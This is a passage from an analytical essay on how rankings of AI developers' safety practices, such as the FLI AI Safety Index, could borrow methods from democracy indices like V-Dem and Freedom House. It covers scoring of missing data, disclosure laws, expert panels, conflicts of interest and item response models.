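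FLI says it can't verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. Election monitors exist so that nobody has to make that assumption about a government. An AI index can't send monitors, but it could ask companies for documents instead of descriptions. For example, it could request a testing contract with the prices redacted, which is much harder to fake than a statement that the testers were free to publish.

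### When nobody reports a problem

FLI's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret a lack of reports. They had no reports of whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, or of retaliation against whistleblowers there. Some reviewers concluded that there was "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of known incidents.

Who is right depends on how likely it is that an incident would have become public. Suppose an expert starts with a 50% probability that a company has punished an employee for raising concerns. If journalists would uncover four out of five such cases, finding no report lowers that probability to about 17%, but if they would uncover only one in ten, it falls only to about 47%. Reviewers found signs of trouble at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, all of which reporters follow closely. Mistral and Z.ai probably get much less of that attention, so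 the reviewers who saw little to evaluate have the better case.

All three companies got an F for governance and accountability anyway, but such a disagreement could easily decide the grade of a company with a somewhat better record.

### Three ways to score an unknown

An index needs a rule for missing information, and the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are ten indicators, each worth 0 to 4 points. Company X discloses enough to score four of them and averages 3 on those, while Company Y discloses enough to score all ten and averages 2.4. If missing indicators count as zero, Y leads by 24 points to 12, but if the index averages only the scored indicators, X leads by 3 to 2.4.

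| Rule for unknowns | Company X | Company Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 30% | 60% | Y |
| Skip them | 75% | 60% | X |
| Leave them open | 30% to 90% | 60% | Undecided |

Counting unknowns as zero rewards disclosure, because publishing even a terrible practice can't lower a company's score. Wan et al. and Wang et al. both use this rule. It is clearly right for a transparency index, which measures disclosure, but in a safety index it treats a company with excellent but secret security as if it had none.

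Marking companies down for blanks also penalizes them when a document exists but the searchers missed it. For the six companies without reports of their own, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the human team's search. On average, for 13 of the 100 indicators, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed, while the humans found information that the agent had missed for eight.

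Leaving undisclosed items out of the score rewards companies for disclosing selectively. Suppose X scores 4, 4, 3 and 1 out of 4 on four items. If it deletes the web page that the 1 was based on, its overall score rises from 75% to 92%, even though its conduct hasn't changed. The new score is accurate only if X's hidden practices are as good as its visible ones, which is unlikely when X decides which ones are visible.

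Leaving unknowns open rewards nobody for silence and punishes nobody for it. X scores 30% if its six hidden practices all deserve a 0 and 90% if they all deserve a 4. The calculation also shows what a reader would have to believe to put X first, which is that the hidden practices average more than 2. The drawback is that with several secretive companies the ranges overlap, and there may be no ranking left to publish. (An index could also fill each gap with an estimate, as the EIU does when it borrows survey results from similar countries. With nine companies, there is seldom a similar one to borrow from.)

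An indicator that doesn't apply to a company should be left out of its score, since leaving it out doesn't help the company hide anything. Wang and colleagues instead gave companies full marks for watermarking sound and images even if they made no models that produce either. A company could get four of the 30 points this way, as many as Apple earned in total.

FLI lets its reviewers decide how to score companies that disclose little. They also choose their own weights within each domain, so two reviewers could apply different rules to the same company. The best default is probably to rank companies by the low end of their score range and print the whole range next to it. The main exception is information that would help an attacker, such as how a company guards its model weights. In that case, an auditor could inspect the evidence in confidence and publish only the score.

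### What the law makes companies disclose

A company's failure to disclose is more informative when the law requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. From 2027, California will publish yearly reports on these incidents, but without company names, so the reports will be of little use for a ranking.

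New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a public safety framework, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York bills. It adds a requirement that independent third parties audit developers' safety practices every year, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). This could matter more to a ranking than anything in the other two bills. If the audits are published, raters would no longer have to take companies at their word, at least on the points the auditors checked.

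In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and its penalties since August 2026. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying, calls for much more disclosure, but most of it goes to the EU's AI Office. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks send the office their safety framework, a report on each model and notice of serious incidents. They have to publish summaries of the framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the whole code by late 2025, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among those that had not signed. Signing is weak evidence of openness, since Mistral signed the whole code and scored 18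 on the index.

American federal rules may soon add to this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three bills before Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally, though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

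Under the laws already in force, the public mostly gets plans and summaries, while incident reports go to officials. An index can fairly give a company a zero for not publishing a document that the law requires it to publish, because the company has no good excuse. When the law requires disclosure only to a regulator, the public can't tell a diligent company from a negligent one, so the indicator should be left unscored unless the company chooses to publish the information.

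### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no safety frameworks, partly because of where they operate. American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies follow state rules, some still in draft. FLI therefore gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. FLI leaves open whether a company is more likely to keep its own promise or to follow its government's draft rule.

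Binding national rules require companies to register their algorithms, assess security before launch, label AI-generated content and record where their training data came from. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and the authorities can suspend a service or revoke its licence. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether companies comply with the binding rules, so companies largely treat them as compulsory. Local AI regulations mostly offer incentives such as subsidies and computing vouchers, which a company can lose if it does not comply.

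These duties are heavier than any in SB 53, but they cover different dangers. According to FLI, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all got an F for risk assessment. For current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- and DeepSeek a D-. This pattern is consistent with what the rules cover, though benchmark results also weighed heavily in the grades for current harms.

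Language also makes scoring harder. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker do an extra search for information on Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they still warn that their indicators may assume Western institutions. On 16 of the indicators for Alibaba, the AI agent found information the human team had missed, so a low score for a Chinese company needs more checking than the same score for an American one.

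Freedom House and V-Dem put practice ahead of legal texts, and an index of AI developers should likewise give no credit merely for being subject to a strict law. A Chinese filing duty shows that a company had to assess its model's security, but not how well it did so. Reviewers could ask the three companies for the assessments they already have to prepare. If the companies refused, the reviewers would at least know which documents they lacked.

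## Choosing the experts and running the scoring

Two well-informed people can read the same evidence about a company and score it differently, so an index needs a way to choose its scorers and a rule for handling their disagreements. Freedom House brings its scorers together in a meeting, V-Dem has its scorers work separately and combines their answers statistically, and the EIU relies mostly on its own staff.

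### How the democracy indices score a country

At Freedom House, an analyst drafts a report on a country and proposes a score from 0 to 4 for each of the 25 questions. The analyst starts from last year's score and normally changes it only if something happened during the year, such as a crackdown on the media. The analyst then defends the proposals at a regional review meeting with Freedom House staff and outside advisers. The participants look for a consensus, but the staff make the final decision. For the 2026 edition, Freedom House (2026) worked with 134 analysts and 28 advisers from universities, think tanks and human rights groups.

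A meeting can catch mistakes that a lone analyst would miss. An adviser might ask why one country's courts got a 2 when a neighbour with the same problems got a 3. But one persuasive person can sway the whole room, and readers would never know, because they see only the agreed score and not the one the analyst first proposed. The acknowledgements to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) list fewer than 90 of the analysts and 20 of the advisers by name, and don't show who covered which country.

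Each V-Dem expert fills in online questionnaires on subjects they know, such as elections or the judiciary, and doesn't have to agree with anyone else. V-Dem wants at least five experts for every question in every country. It usually recruits seven or more because some drop out, and the 2026 data had an average of 5.1 experts per country and questionnaire. In the project's early years, its managers typically listed 100 to 200 candidates for each country.

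Coppedge and colleagues give five criteria for choosing among the candidates. Experts need documented knowledge of the subject and must be willing to spend time on the questions. Normally at least three of the five experts should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, which guards against a Western bias. The group should also mix professional backgrounds. The last criterion is impartiality. V-Dem disqualifies candidates with close ties, past or present, to a political party, a senior official or a politically affiliated think tank. Where impartial people are hard to find, it tries to recruit experts with differing political views.

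V-Dem never reveals who its current experts are, and will neither confirm nor deny that a particular person took part. Some live under governments that might punish them, and others in countries that could become repressive later. Governments also have a motive to pressure the experts, since international bodies use the data in their own assessments. But V-Dem does publish every expert's ratings without the name, so researchers can see how much the experts disagreed. Experts also rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, and V-Dem uses these ratings when it combines the answers.

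The experts get only a small payment, but V-Dem still costs about $1 million a year to run and cost more than $4.5 million to build, according to Lindberg and Medzihorsky (2020) in *Data for Politics*.

Much less is public about the EIU. Loayza, Jiang and colleagues report in *Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) Methodology Update Reproducibility Package* that staff in its regional offices produce the scores using structured checklists, and a central team reviews them. Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) reports one or two experts per country, and notes that the EIU releases scores for its five categories but not for the 60 questions. The EIU report for 2025 mentions a network of 400 analysts and introduces three senior people, but doesn't identify any of them as the scorer of a particular country. Its table of contents lists no chapter on methodology. A reader who thinks the Philippines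 deserved a better score for political culture can't find out which answers lowered the score or who gave them.

### The panel behind the AI Safety Index

FLI does almost the reverse of V-Dem, publishing the names of its scorers and hiding their scores. Its 2026 panel had seven members:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- David Krueger, who works on AI alignment at the University of Montreal
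- Sharon Li, who studies reliable AI at the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Tegan Maharaj, who studies responsible AI at HEC Montréal
- Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford
- Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing
- Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth advocacy group Encode

FLI's staff gathered the evidence into one file of about 85 pages and sent it to the panel on 3 June, along with the companies' survey answers. Each reviewer then graded the companies from A to F, only in the domains that matched their expertise, and could add short justifications. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

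| | Who scores | How differences are settled | Names public? | Individual scores public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | Analysts, then advisers | Regional meetings, with staff deciding | Partly | No |
| V-Dem | Usually five or more experts per question | Statistical model | No | Yes |
| EIU | One or two of its own experts per country | Discussion and central review | No | No |
| FLI | Up to seven reviewers per domain | Plain average | Yes | No |

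FLI's shared file gives all its reviewers the same facts to start from, whereas two of V-Dem's experts may disagree because one knew about a court case that the other had missed. FLI also publishes the file, so anyone can check what the reviewers were given. The drawback is that mistakes in the file don't average out across reviewers. If FLI's staff overlooked a company's policy on outside testing, it would be missing from the file every reviewer used.

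Because the individual grades are secret, readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. An average of C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the reviewers gave an A and the other half an F. Small gaps in the ranking may also depend on one reviewer. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Z.ai a D- instead of a D, its overall score would have dropped by 0.0125, enough to swap the two companies.

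Comparisons between domains are even less reliable, because different people graded different domains. FLI reports that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain, which may well be true. But if the strictest reviewers graded that domain, their strictness explains some of the gap, and nobody outside FLI can work out how much.

FLI could fix most of this by publishing each reviewer's grades under a label such as "Reviewer A". With only seven named people on the panel, companies might guess which reviewer gave which grades, and a reviewer could lose research access or funding. If that risk is too great, FLI could still publish the highest and lowest grade each company received in each domain.

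### What makes an expert reliable

Because V-Dem keeps individual ratings, researchers can study which experts are reliable. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019), in *What makes experts reliable?*, randomly picked six of V-Dem's 121 expert-coded questions, on subjects ranging from the harassment of journalists to the autonomy of opposition parties. They estimated how far each expert's ratings differed from those of colleagues who scored the same cases, after adjusting for differences in strictness, and then looked for traits that the more reliable experts shared.

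Most traits made little difference to how reliable experts were. Men and women did about equally well, and neither age nor type of employer mattered much. Experts who lived in the country they scored did no better on the whole than those who lived elsewhere. But experts who varied their scores more tended to be more reliable on all six questions, probably because they were paying attention to changes. More confident experts did better on five of the six. Experts who failed a very basic test of knowledge, by rating Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic, did worse on four.

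A "reliable" expert here is one who agrees with the other experts, even if they are wrong. If four out of five experts share a mistake, the fifth looks unreliable. The researchers also help to run V-Dem, so they have some interest in finding that its experts are sound. An index of AI developers could still copy two easy ideas from this work. It could ask its reviewers how confident they are in each grade, and it could include a few questions with known answers, such as whether DeepSeek has published a safety framework. A reviewer who wrongly answers yes should probably not grade safety frameworks.

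### Political bias

Experts can agree with one another and still be biased, because they may all lean the same way. In *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, Bollen and Paxton (2000) looked for bias by comparing several sets of ratings of the same countries from 1972 to 1988. If one judge consistently scores a certain kind of country lower than the other ratings suggest, the judge's bias is probably the reason.

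Bollen and Paxton found systematic errors of this kind, specific to individual judges. The errors could come from the information a judge had, how the judge interpreted it, or how the judge turned it into a number, so they were not necessarily signs of favouritism.

The political scientist Nils Steiner tested the accusation that Freedom House favors countries with close ties to the United States. He compared its scores for those countries with scores from other indices. An early version of his work is titled *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores*, and the final article appeared in 2016. He found strong evidence of favoritism for the years before 1988 and weaker, more mixed evidence for later years.

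Freedom House can reasonably reply that the worst results describe a procedure it no longer uses, since Raymond Gastil, who designed the original method, produced the ratings only until 1989, when a larger team took over. A gap between two indices also doesn't show which of them is wrong. V-Dem's own checks found only limited bias, and its experts tended to be stricter about their own country, according to Our World in Data's *The ‘Varieties of Democracy’ data*.

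The rankings of AI developers could have a similar problem. Some reviewers may favor Anthropic, which leads five of FLI's six domains, because many of its staff come from the same research community as they do. It is somewhat reassuring that SaferAI also put Anthropic first for its safety framework, and that the study of the White House commitments put it second, just behind OpenAI. But SaferAI belongs to much the same community, and nine companies are far too few for the statistics that Bollen and Paxton used on countries. The best check would be to compare the grades a company gets from reviewers with ties to it and from those without, which is impossible while the individual grades are secret.

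### Who could be an expert on a company?

V-Dem can usually find five people who know a country well and are independent of its government, because most countries have millions of residents. Independent experts on an AI company are harder to find, because nearly everyone with inside knowledge works there, used to work there or has a contract with it.

| Possible expert | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Legal risk |
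|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee | Unpublished tests, internal debates before a launch | Salary, shares, loyalty to colleagues | High: dismissal or a lawsuit for breach of confidence |
| Former employee | Similar, but soon out of date | Remaining shares, a grudge, or a job with a competitor | Considerable: confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements |
| Outside tester | A few models in depth | Needs the company's goodwill to test the next model | Depends on the testing contract |
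| Academic with company funding | Research literature and public documents | Grants, computing power, students' job prospects | Low |
| Campaigner | Policies, lobbying and past promises | A public position to defend | Low |

If an index extended V-Dem's rule on past and present ties to cover companies, it would lose the first three groups and most of the inside knowledge. But if it ignored the rule, people would be grading their own employer or their employer's main competitor.

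The index can avoid this problem by treating insiders as witnesses rather than judges. A former employee can say whether the safety team had the power to delay a launch without grading the company. The index would need to check such testimony against documents or a second witness, since someone with a grudge can sound like someone reporting a real problem. It would also need legal advice, because whistleblower laws tend to protect people who go to a regulator more than people who fill in a questionnaire for a ranking. V-Dem's practice of hiding names would protect company insiders less than it protects experts who rate countries. If only ten people attended the meeting before a launch, a detailed account of it could identify the source.

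Outside testers are harder to place. They may be the only independent people who have examined a model without its trained refusals, but a tester who gives a developer an F may not get the next model. They could supply evidence on the companies they test and grade none of them. (Letting them grade only the other companies doesn't solve the problem, because a low grade for a competitor also pleases the client.)

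Campaigners and company-funded academics could reasonably sit on a panel if readers know about their ties. Excluding every academic who has accepted a grant or free computing power from an AI company might leave very few who understand the technical evidence. FLI says it chose its reviewers partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest", and nothing in the report suggests otherwise. But the published biographies list posts and prizes without mentioning funding. One mentions advising industry leaders, which may be harmless, but readers would want to know which companies and whether they paid. FLI's survey already asks companies about their financial ties to outside testers, any role in governing them, and whether a tester depends on the company's business. FLI could ask its own panel the same questions and publish the answers.

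Reviewers' opinions should be treated differently from their financial interests. V-Dem avoids spokespeople for a party or an "ideological tendency". Krueger initiated a prominent public statement on the risks of AI, and Revanur leads an organisation that lobbies for regulation. It would be silly to ban everyone who worries about AI from judging AI safety, just as nobody would demand election experts with no opinion on whether elections are good. But V-Dem's fallback for hard cases, choosing a group with differing views, would suit FLI well. The low grades for existential safety would be more convincing if one or two equally qualified reviewers who consider the risk of extinction exaggerated also gave low grades. Those reviewers might refuse to grade that domain, which would also be worth knowing.

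### AI systems as assistants and scorers

An AI system could read FLI's whole evidence file in minutes and apply the same written scale to all nine companies without getting tired. There is already a good case for using AI to find evidence, since the AI agent that repeated the transparency index team's search found information the team had missed. The agent also overlooked some of the team's findings, so the two worked best together.

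That result is about searching, though, and scoring takes a different kind of judgment. Deciding whether a policy names a person who can stop a launch is close to searching, and a model could probably draft such scores for people to check. Deciding whether that person would dare to use the power is much harder, especially when the evidence is the company's own writing. Companies would also learn which model did the scoring and could write their policies to get higher scores from it.

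Using models as graders also creates a conflict of interest, because most of the strongest models come from the companies in the ranking. Using Claude to grade Anthropic, or GPT to grade OpenAI, would look bad even if the model were fair. An index could run models from several companies and publish how each graded its own maker. Before relying on any of them, it should have them grade the evidence file from an old edition and compare the results with the human grades. For now, outsiders could make this comparison only with FLI's averages, so they couldn't tell whether a model differs from the panel more than the reviewers differ from one another.

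### Who publishes the ranking

A publisher can distort an index even when its experts are good. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rank. In 2020, the Bank paused the report because of irregularities in the data. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and reported in 2021 that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior figures at the Bank. When the data were altered, the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase from its members, including China. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the changes were made, rejected the findings about her role. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

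The pressure came from above, after the outside contributors had finished their work, so choosing better contributors would not have helped. Publishing every change that staff made to a score after the experts submitted it, along with the reason, might have helped. Freedom House could use such a record too, because its staff decide the final scores. FLI needs one less, since it says it only averages the panel's grades.

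Funding can also put pressure on an index. The EIU scores governments and also sells its analysis to governments. Government agencies and private foundations fund V-Dem, according to Our World in Data. Freedom House has long depended on American government grants for much of its other work, which is one reason some people suspect it of favouring American allies. It says that no government money went into the 2026 edition of *Freedom in the World*, but the donors to that edition include Google and Meta. Freedom House says that its staff alone are responsible for the content, and neither company has an obvious stake in, say, Bolivia's score. In a ranking of AI developers, the same two donors would be funding their own evaluation, and a statement of editorial independence would not be enough to reassure readers.

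FLI has the opposite conflict of interest, because it campaigns for stricter rules on AI and bad grades support its case. It has some real safeguards: the reviewers give the grades, the evidence is public, and the standards for one company don't depend on how the others perform. But FLI also chooses the indicators, gathers the evidence and picks the reviewers, and each of these can shift the results even if everyone is honest. A campaigning organisation that wants people to trust its ranking would do well to let another body, such as a university or a scientific academy, appoint the reviewers.

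Sceptics could do that themselves, since the evidence file is public. A group with no stake in AI regulation could recruit seven reviewers, give them the same 85 pages and survey answers, and publish all their grades. If the second panel also put Anthropic first with a C+ and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, it would be much harder to blame the results on FLI's choice of reviewers. The exercise would not settle whether FLI had chosen the right indicators or left anything out of the file.

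## Combining the scores of experts who use the scale differently

FLI's plain average works well if all its reviewers mean the same thing by a C. V-Dem assumes that its experts don't, so it uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how reliable each of them is. The model suits a project with thousands of experts, but a panel of seven provides much less data for those estimates.

### How a plain average can mislead

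Suppose two companies, A and B, differ in how carefully they test their models. On a scale for this latent trait, the average company is at 0, A is at 0.8 and B is at −0.2. Two raters score the companies from 0 to 4 without making mistakes. They differ only in their rater thresholds, the points on the latent trait at which a rater moves from one score to the next. Rater 1's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so a company between 0.5 and 1.5 gets a 3. Rater 2 is stricter, with each threshold 0.7 higher.

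| Who scores | Company A | Company B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 scores both | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 2 scores both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 1 scores A, rater 2 scores B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 2 scores A, rater 1 scores B | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If a different rater scores each company, A comes out either two points ahead of B or level with it, depending on which rater scores which company. V-Dem constantly faces this risk because most of its experts score only one country.

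If both raters score both companies, the averages are 2.5 and 1.5, and the comparison is fair. Rater 2's strictness still lowers both averages, which matters when grades depend on fixed score boundaries.

Raters can also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose one reviewer gives company P an A and company Q a D, while two others give P a C and Q a B-. With FLI's number values (4.0 for an A, 2.7 for a B-, 2.0 for a C and 1.0 for a D), P averages 2.67 and Q 2.13. P ranks higher even though two of the three reviewers preferred Q. The first reviewer may have noticed something important or may just give extreme grades more freely, but the average is the same either way.

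Five experts can all give a country a 3 and still disagree about how well it is doing if they have different ideas of what a 3 means.

### V-Dem's model

V-Dem uses an item response model, which estimates the latent trait together with each expert's thresholds and reliability. The method comes from educational testing, where the latent trait is a student's ability. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which assumes that an expert first forms an impression of a country and then turns it into a score.

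The impression is the true value plus an error:

perceived value = z + e

Here *z* is the true value and *e* is the error, which is sometimes positive and sometimes negative but averages zero. The typical size of an expert's errors is σ, so a reliable expert has a small σ. The expert then gives the score whose thresholds lie on either side of the perceived value. If τₖ is the threshold that a country must pass to get a score of *k*, the probability of that score is:

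Pr(score = k) = F((τₖ₊₁ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ − z) / σ)

F(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve, falls below x. In words, the probability of a 3 is the probability that the perceived value falls below the threshold for a 4, minus the probability that it falls below the threshold for a 3. (The lowest score has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one, so the formula uses minus and plus infinity there.)

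For company A and rater 1, the formula with a σ of 0.5 gives a 65% chance of a 3, a 27% chance of a 2 and an 8% chance of a 4. With a σ of 2, the chance of a 3 drops to 20%, and the most likely score is a 4. We can learn little about the company from such a rater's score.

V-Dem has to estimate all these quantities from the pattern of scores. If one expert consistently scores the same cases lower than colleagues do, the model treats that expert as strict and adjusts for it. If an expert's scores are sometimes higher and sometimes lower for no apparent reason, the model treats that expert as unreliable and gives those scores less weight. Like the study by Marquardt and colleagues, the model can't detect a mistake that all the experts share.

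The model also detects favouritism poorly. Pemstein and colleagues say that it largely assumes away systematic biases other than differences in thresholds. It could correct for a reviewer who is generous to every company, since that reviewer would look lenient, but one who is generous only to Anthropic would look slightly unreliable or might pull Anthropic's estimate upwards.

### What the model assumes before it sees the scores

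The model is Bayesian, meaning it starts from assumptions called priors and revises them using the data. V-Dem needs priors for all three kinds of unknown.

The model measures each expert's reliability as 1/σ, which is higher for better experts. The prior on 1/σ is centred on 1 and excludes negative values, on the assumption that every expert at least knows which end of the scale is better.

The model assumes that experts on the same country have similar thresholds, and that average thresholds are similar across countries. The spread is set to 0.2 in both cases. Pemstein and colleagues chose this number after a lot of experimentation and call it somewhat arbitrary.

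V-Dem centres its prior for a country's true value on the average of the raw scores from that country's experts, weighted by their confidence and put on a common scale. The model therefore starts from roughly the plain average and moves away from it where the data justify this. Many such models start every case at zero instead, but when V-Dem tried that, the estimates for countries with few links to the rest of the data drifted towards the middle. For example, all the experts agreed that the Netherlands was free from political killings in 2013 and 2014, the only period for which they were unanimous about this. Starting from zero, the model still scored those years lower than the years just before, whereas with the current prior they get the highest score of any period.

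Once the model has estimated the experts' impressions, a country's score is the average of those impressions and the prior, with each expert weighted by their reliability. The prior counts as much as one expert of average reliability, so it gets a sixth of the total weight when five such experts score a country and half when only one does.

### Connecting experts who know different countries

V-Dem needs cases that both an expert on Chile and an expert on Norway have scored to compare the two experts' standards. About 600 of its experts, or 12%, are bridge coders, who score at least one additional country over a long period. They cover an average of 2.5 countries each, according to Coppedge and colleagues. Another 350 experts have scored several countries for a single year. Still, Pemstein and colleagues say there is too little overlap to make countries fully comparable.

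V-Dem therefore also uses anchoring vignettes, short invented cases with no country names or dates, which all experts can score without knowing any particular country. Since everyone reads the same few sentences, a difference in scores can't come from one expert knowing more about the case. V-Dem writes each vignette to fall close to the boundary between two scores, where strict and lenient experts are most likely to disagree. Vignettes also cover scores that an expert might never give a real country, such as a 0 from someone who scores only Sweden.

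The first batch, in 2015 and 2016, had 116 vignettes for 31 questions, and 599 experts scored them. After each update, V-Dem checks whether experts put the vignettes in a consistent order. In 2018, it replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about a fifth of the total. Experts can decline to score vignettes, and those who agree typically get them for a random 20% of their questions.

The model produces a range of plausible values for each country and year. V-Dem publishes the median along with the narrowest interval that has a 68% probability of containing the true value. The interval is wider when there are fewer experts or they disagree more. On political killings in Cambodia, the experts were unanimous about the years of the genocide, but for other years the plausible range often covers three of the five categories. Pemstein and colleagues consider it reasonable to be confident that something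 changed between two years if their 68% intervals don't overlap.

### When the model beats an average

Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, tested whether IRT models improve on a plain average. They used V-Dem's question on political killings, which 1,171 experts had answered for 174 countries. Since nobody knows each country's true level of freedom from political killings, they made up true values, simulated experts with different thresholds and levels of reliability, and measured how close each method came to those values. They did this for 21 combinations of strictness and reliability.

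When the simulated experts were equally reliable and used the scale in the same way, the model and the average did about equally well. The more the experts differed, the more the model outperformed the average. Its advantage was large when reliability varied a lot, but about 18% of the experts in that simulation moved their scores in the wrong direction, which would be an unusually bad panel.

The most relevant result for AI developers comes from a version in which experts scored every year of every country they covered. Marquardt and Pemstein found that with this much overlap and only modest differences between experts, almost every method, including the average, did about equally well. The model still did better when reliability varied widely.

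A simpler model uses one set of thresholds for all experts and shifts the whole set up or down for each expert. In tests, it did best when experts differed only in strictness, and differed enormously. In most other cases, giving each expert separate thresholds was safer.

With V-Dem's real scores, every version of the model correlated at 0.89 or higher with the average. But the correlation between the rankings was as low as 0.72, so the choice of method can matter a good deal for countries with similar scores.

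Marquardt and Pemstein helped to build V-Dem's model, and their simulated experts make the kinds of errors that the model assumes. *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein 2021) partly answered this objection by simulating experts under several sets of assumptions. The average again did as well as the more complex models when experts made small errors, and worse when they made large ones. Medians did poorly under most assumptions, as did models that estimated each expert separately instead of assuming that experts resemble one another.

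### Seven reviewers and nine companies

A ranking of AI developers avoids V-Dem's biggest problem, which is that no expert could score all 174 countries well. One person can read the evidence on nine companies, and FLI's reviewers grade every company in the domains they take on. A strict reviewer therefore lowers all nine companies' grades by a similar amount, and their order within the domain stays about the same.

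The model has many unknowns and few grades to estimate them from. Seven reviewers and nine companies produce at most 63 grades in a domain, and fewer in practice because not every reviewer grades every domain. The Future of Life Institute gives number values for a letter scale from F to A+, which has 13 steps and therefore 12 thresholds. Each reviewer has 12 thresholds and a reliability to estimate, which makes 13 unknowns per reviewer and 91 for the panel. The nine companies' true values bring the total to 100. The institute's website lists values only for the five whole letters, and a five-step scale would have 44 unknowns.

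| Model for one domain (at most 63 grades) | 13-step scale | 5-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds and reliability for each reviewer | 100 | 44 |
| Shared thresholds, with a separate strictness and reliability for each reviewer | 35 | 27 |
| Shared thresholds, with only a separate strictness for each reviewer | 28 | 20 |

(The latent scale has no natural zero or unit, so V-Dem's method effectively settles two of these unknowns by convention. That doesn't help much when there are 100.)

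Because there are more unknowns than grades, many sets of thresholds would fit the grades equally well. A reviewer with nine companies can use at most nine of the 13 grades on the scale, and will probably use far fewer. In existential safety, the panel's averages were two D+s, a D and six Fs. Those grades are almost no help in estimating where each reviewer would draw the line between a B and an A, because no company came close to it.

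The model would still give an answer, but it would depend heavily on the priors. Suppose companies typically differ from the average by one unit, reviewers' errors are typically the same size, and a reviewer grades a company one unit higher than the model predicted. The company may be better than the model estimated, the reviewer may have made an error, or the reviewer may have a low threshold for that grade. With no other evidence about the company, the model raises its estimate by 0.49 if the prior for the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.2, by 0.33 if it is 1, and by only 0.17 if it is 2. V-Dem can check its choice against thousands of experts and still calls it somewhat arbitrary. With nine companies, only one or two may be near any given threshold, so the grades would provide little evidence about which of the three standard deviations is right.

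A five-step scale is more manageable, since the 63 grades at least outnumber the 44 unknowns. But each grade only places a company between two thresholds, so it contains less information than a precise measurement.

No model can remove all the uncertainty in the scores. Even if V-Dem's method were given every threshold and every reviewer's exact impression, seven reviewers of average reliability would leave a standard error of about 0.35 for each company. If the nine companies' true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, neighbours in the ranking would be about 0.37 apart on average, so most neighbours' 68% intervals would overlap. The companies at the top and bottom would still be clearly separate. FLI's reviewers all read the same evidence file and may be more reliable than this assumes, but the calculation is a good reason not to give much weight to a difference of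 one place.

### Getting more out of the same panel

Each vignette adds one unknown, its own true value, but up to seven grades. Seven vignettes per domain would bring the 13-step scale to 112 grades and 107 unknowns. A five-step scale with five vignettes per domain would have 98 grades and 49 unknowns, a much better ratio for less work. The builder also knows roughly where each vignette should fall, and can place some near the top of the scale, where there are no real companies.

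Repeated editions help too, if reviewers keep the same standards. A second edition would add up to 63 grades but only nine unknowns, making 126 grades for 53 unknowns on the five-step scale. FLI's panel stayed largely the same between the last two editions, with Robert Trager as the only new member, and 35 of the 37 indicators carried over. But a reviewer who remembers giving Meta a D last time may give it another D out of habit. V-Dem has the same problem, and counts any stretch of years in which no expert changes a score as a single observation. Otherwise, decades of identical top marks for a northern European country would make its experts look amazingly reliable. An AI index should likewise give little weight to a repeated grade when neither the company nor the evidence has changed. (Reviewers' standards can also drift between editions, which is a problem for any comparison over time.)

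FLI already has the individual grades and could try this privately, without publishing who gave what.

### A sample vignette

Suppose the question is how far a company's safety staff can delay or stop the launch of a model, with answers from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). A vignette for the boundary between 2 (partly) and 3 (largely) could read:

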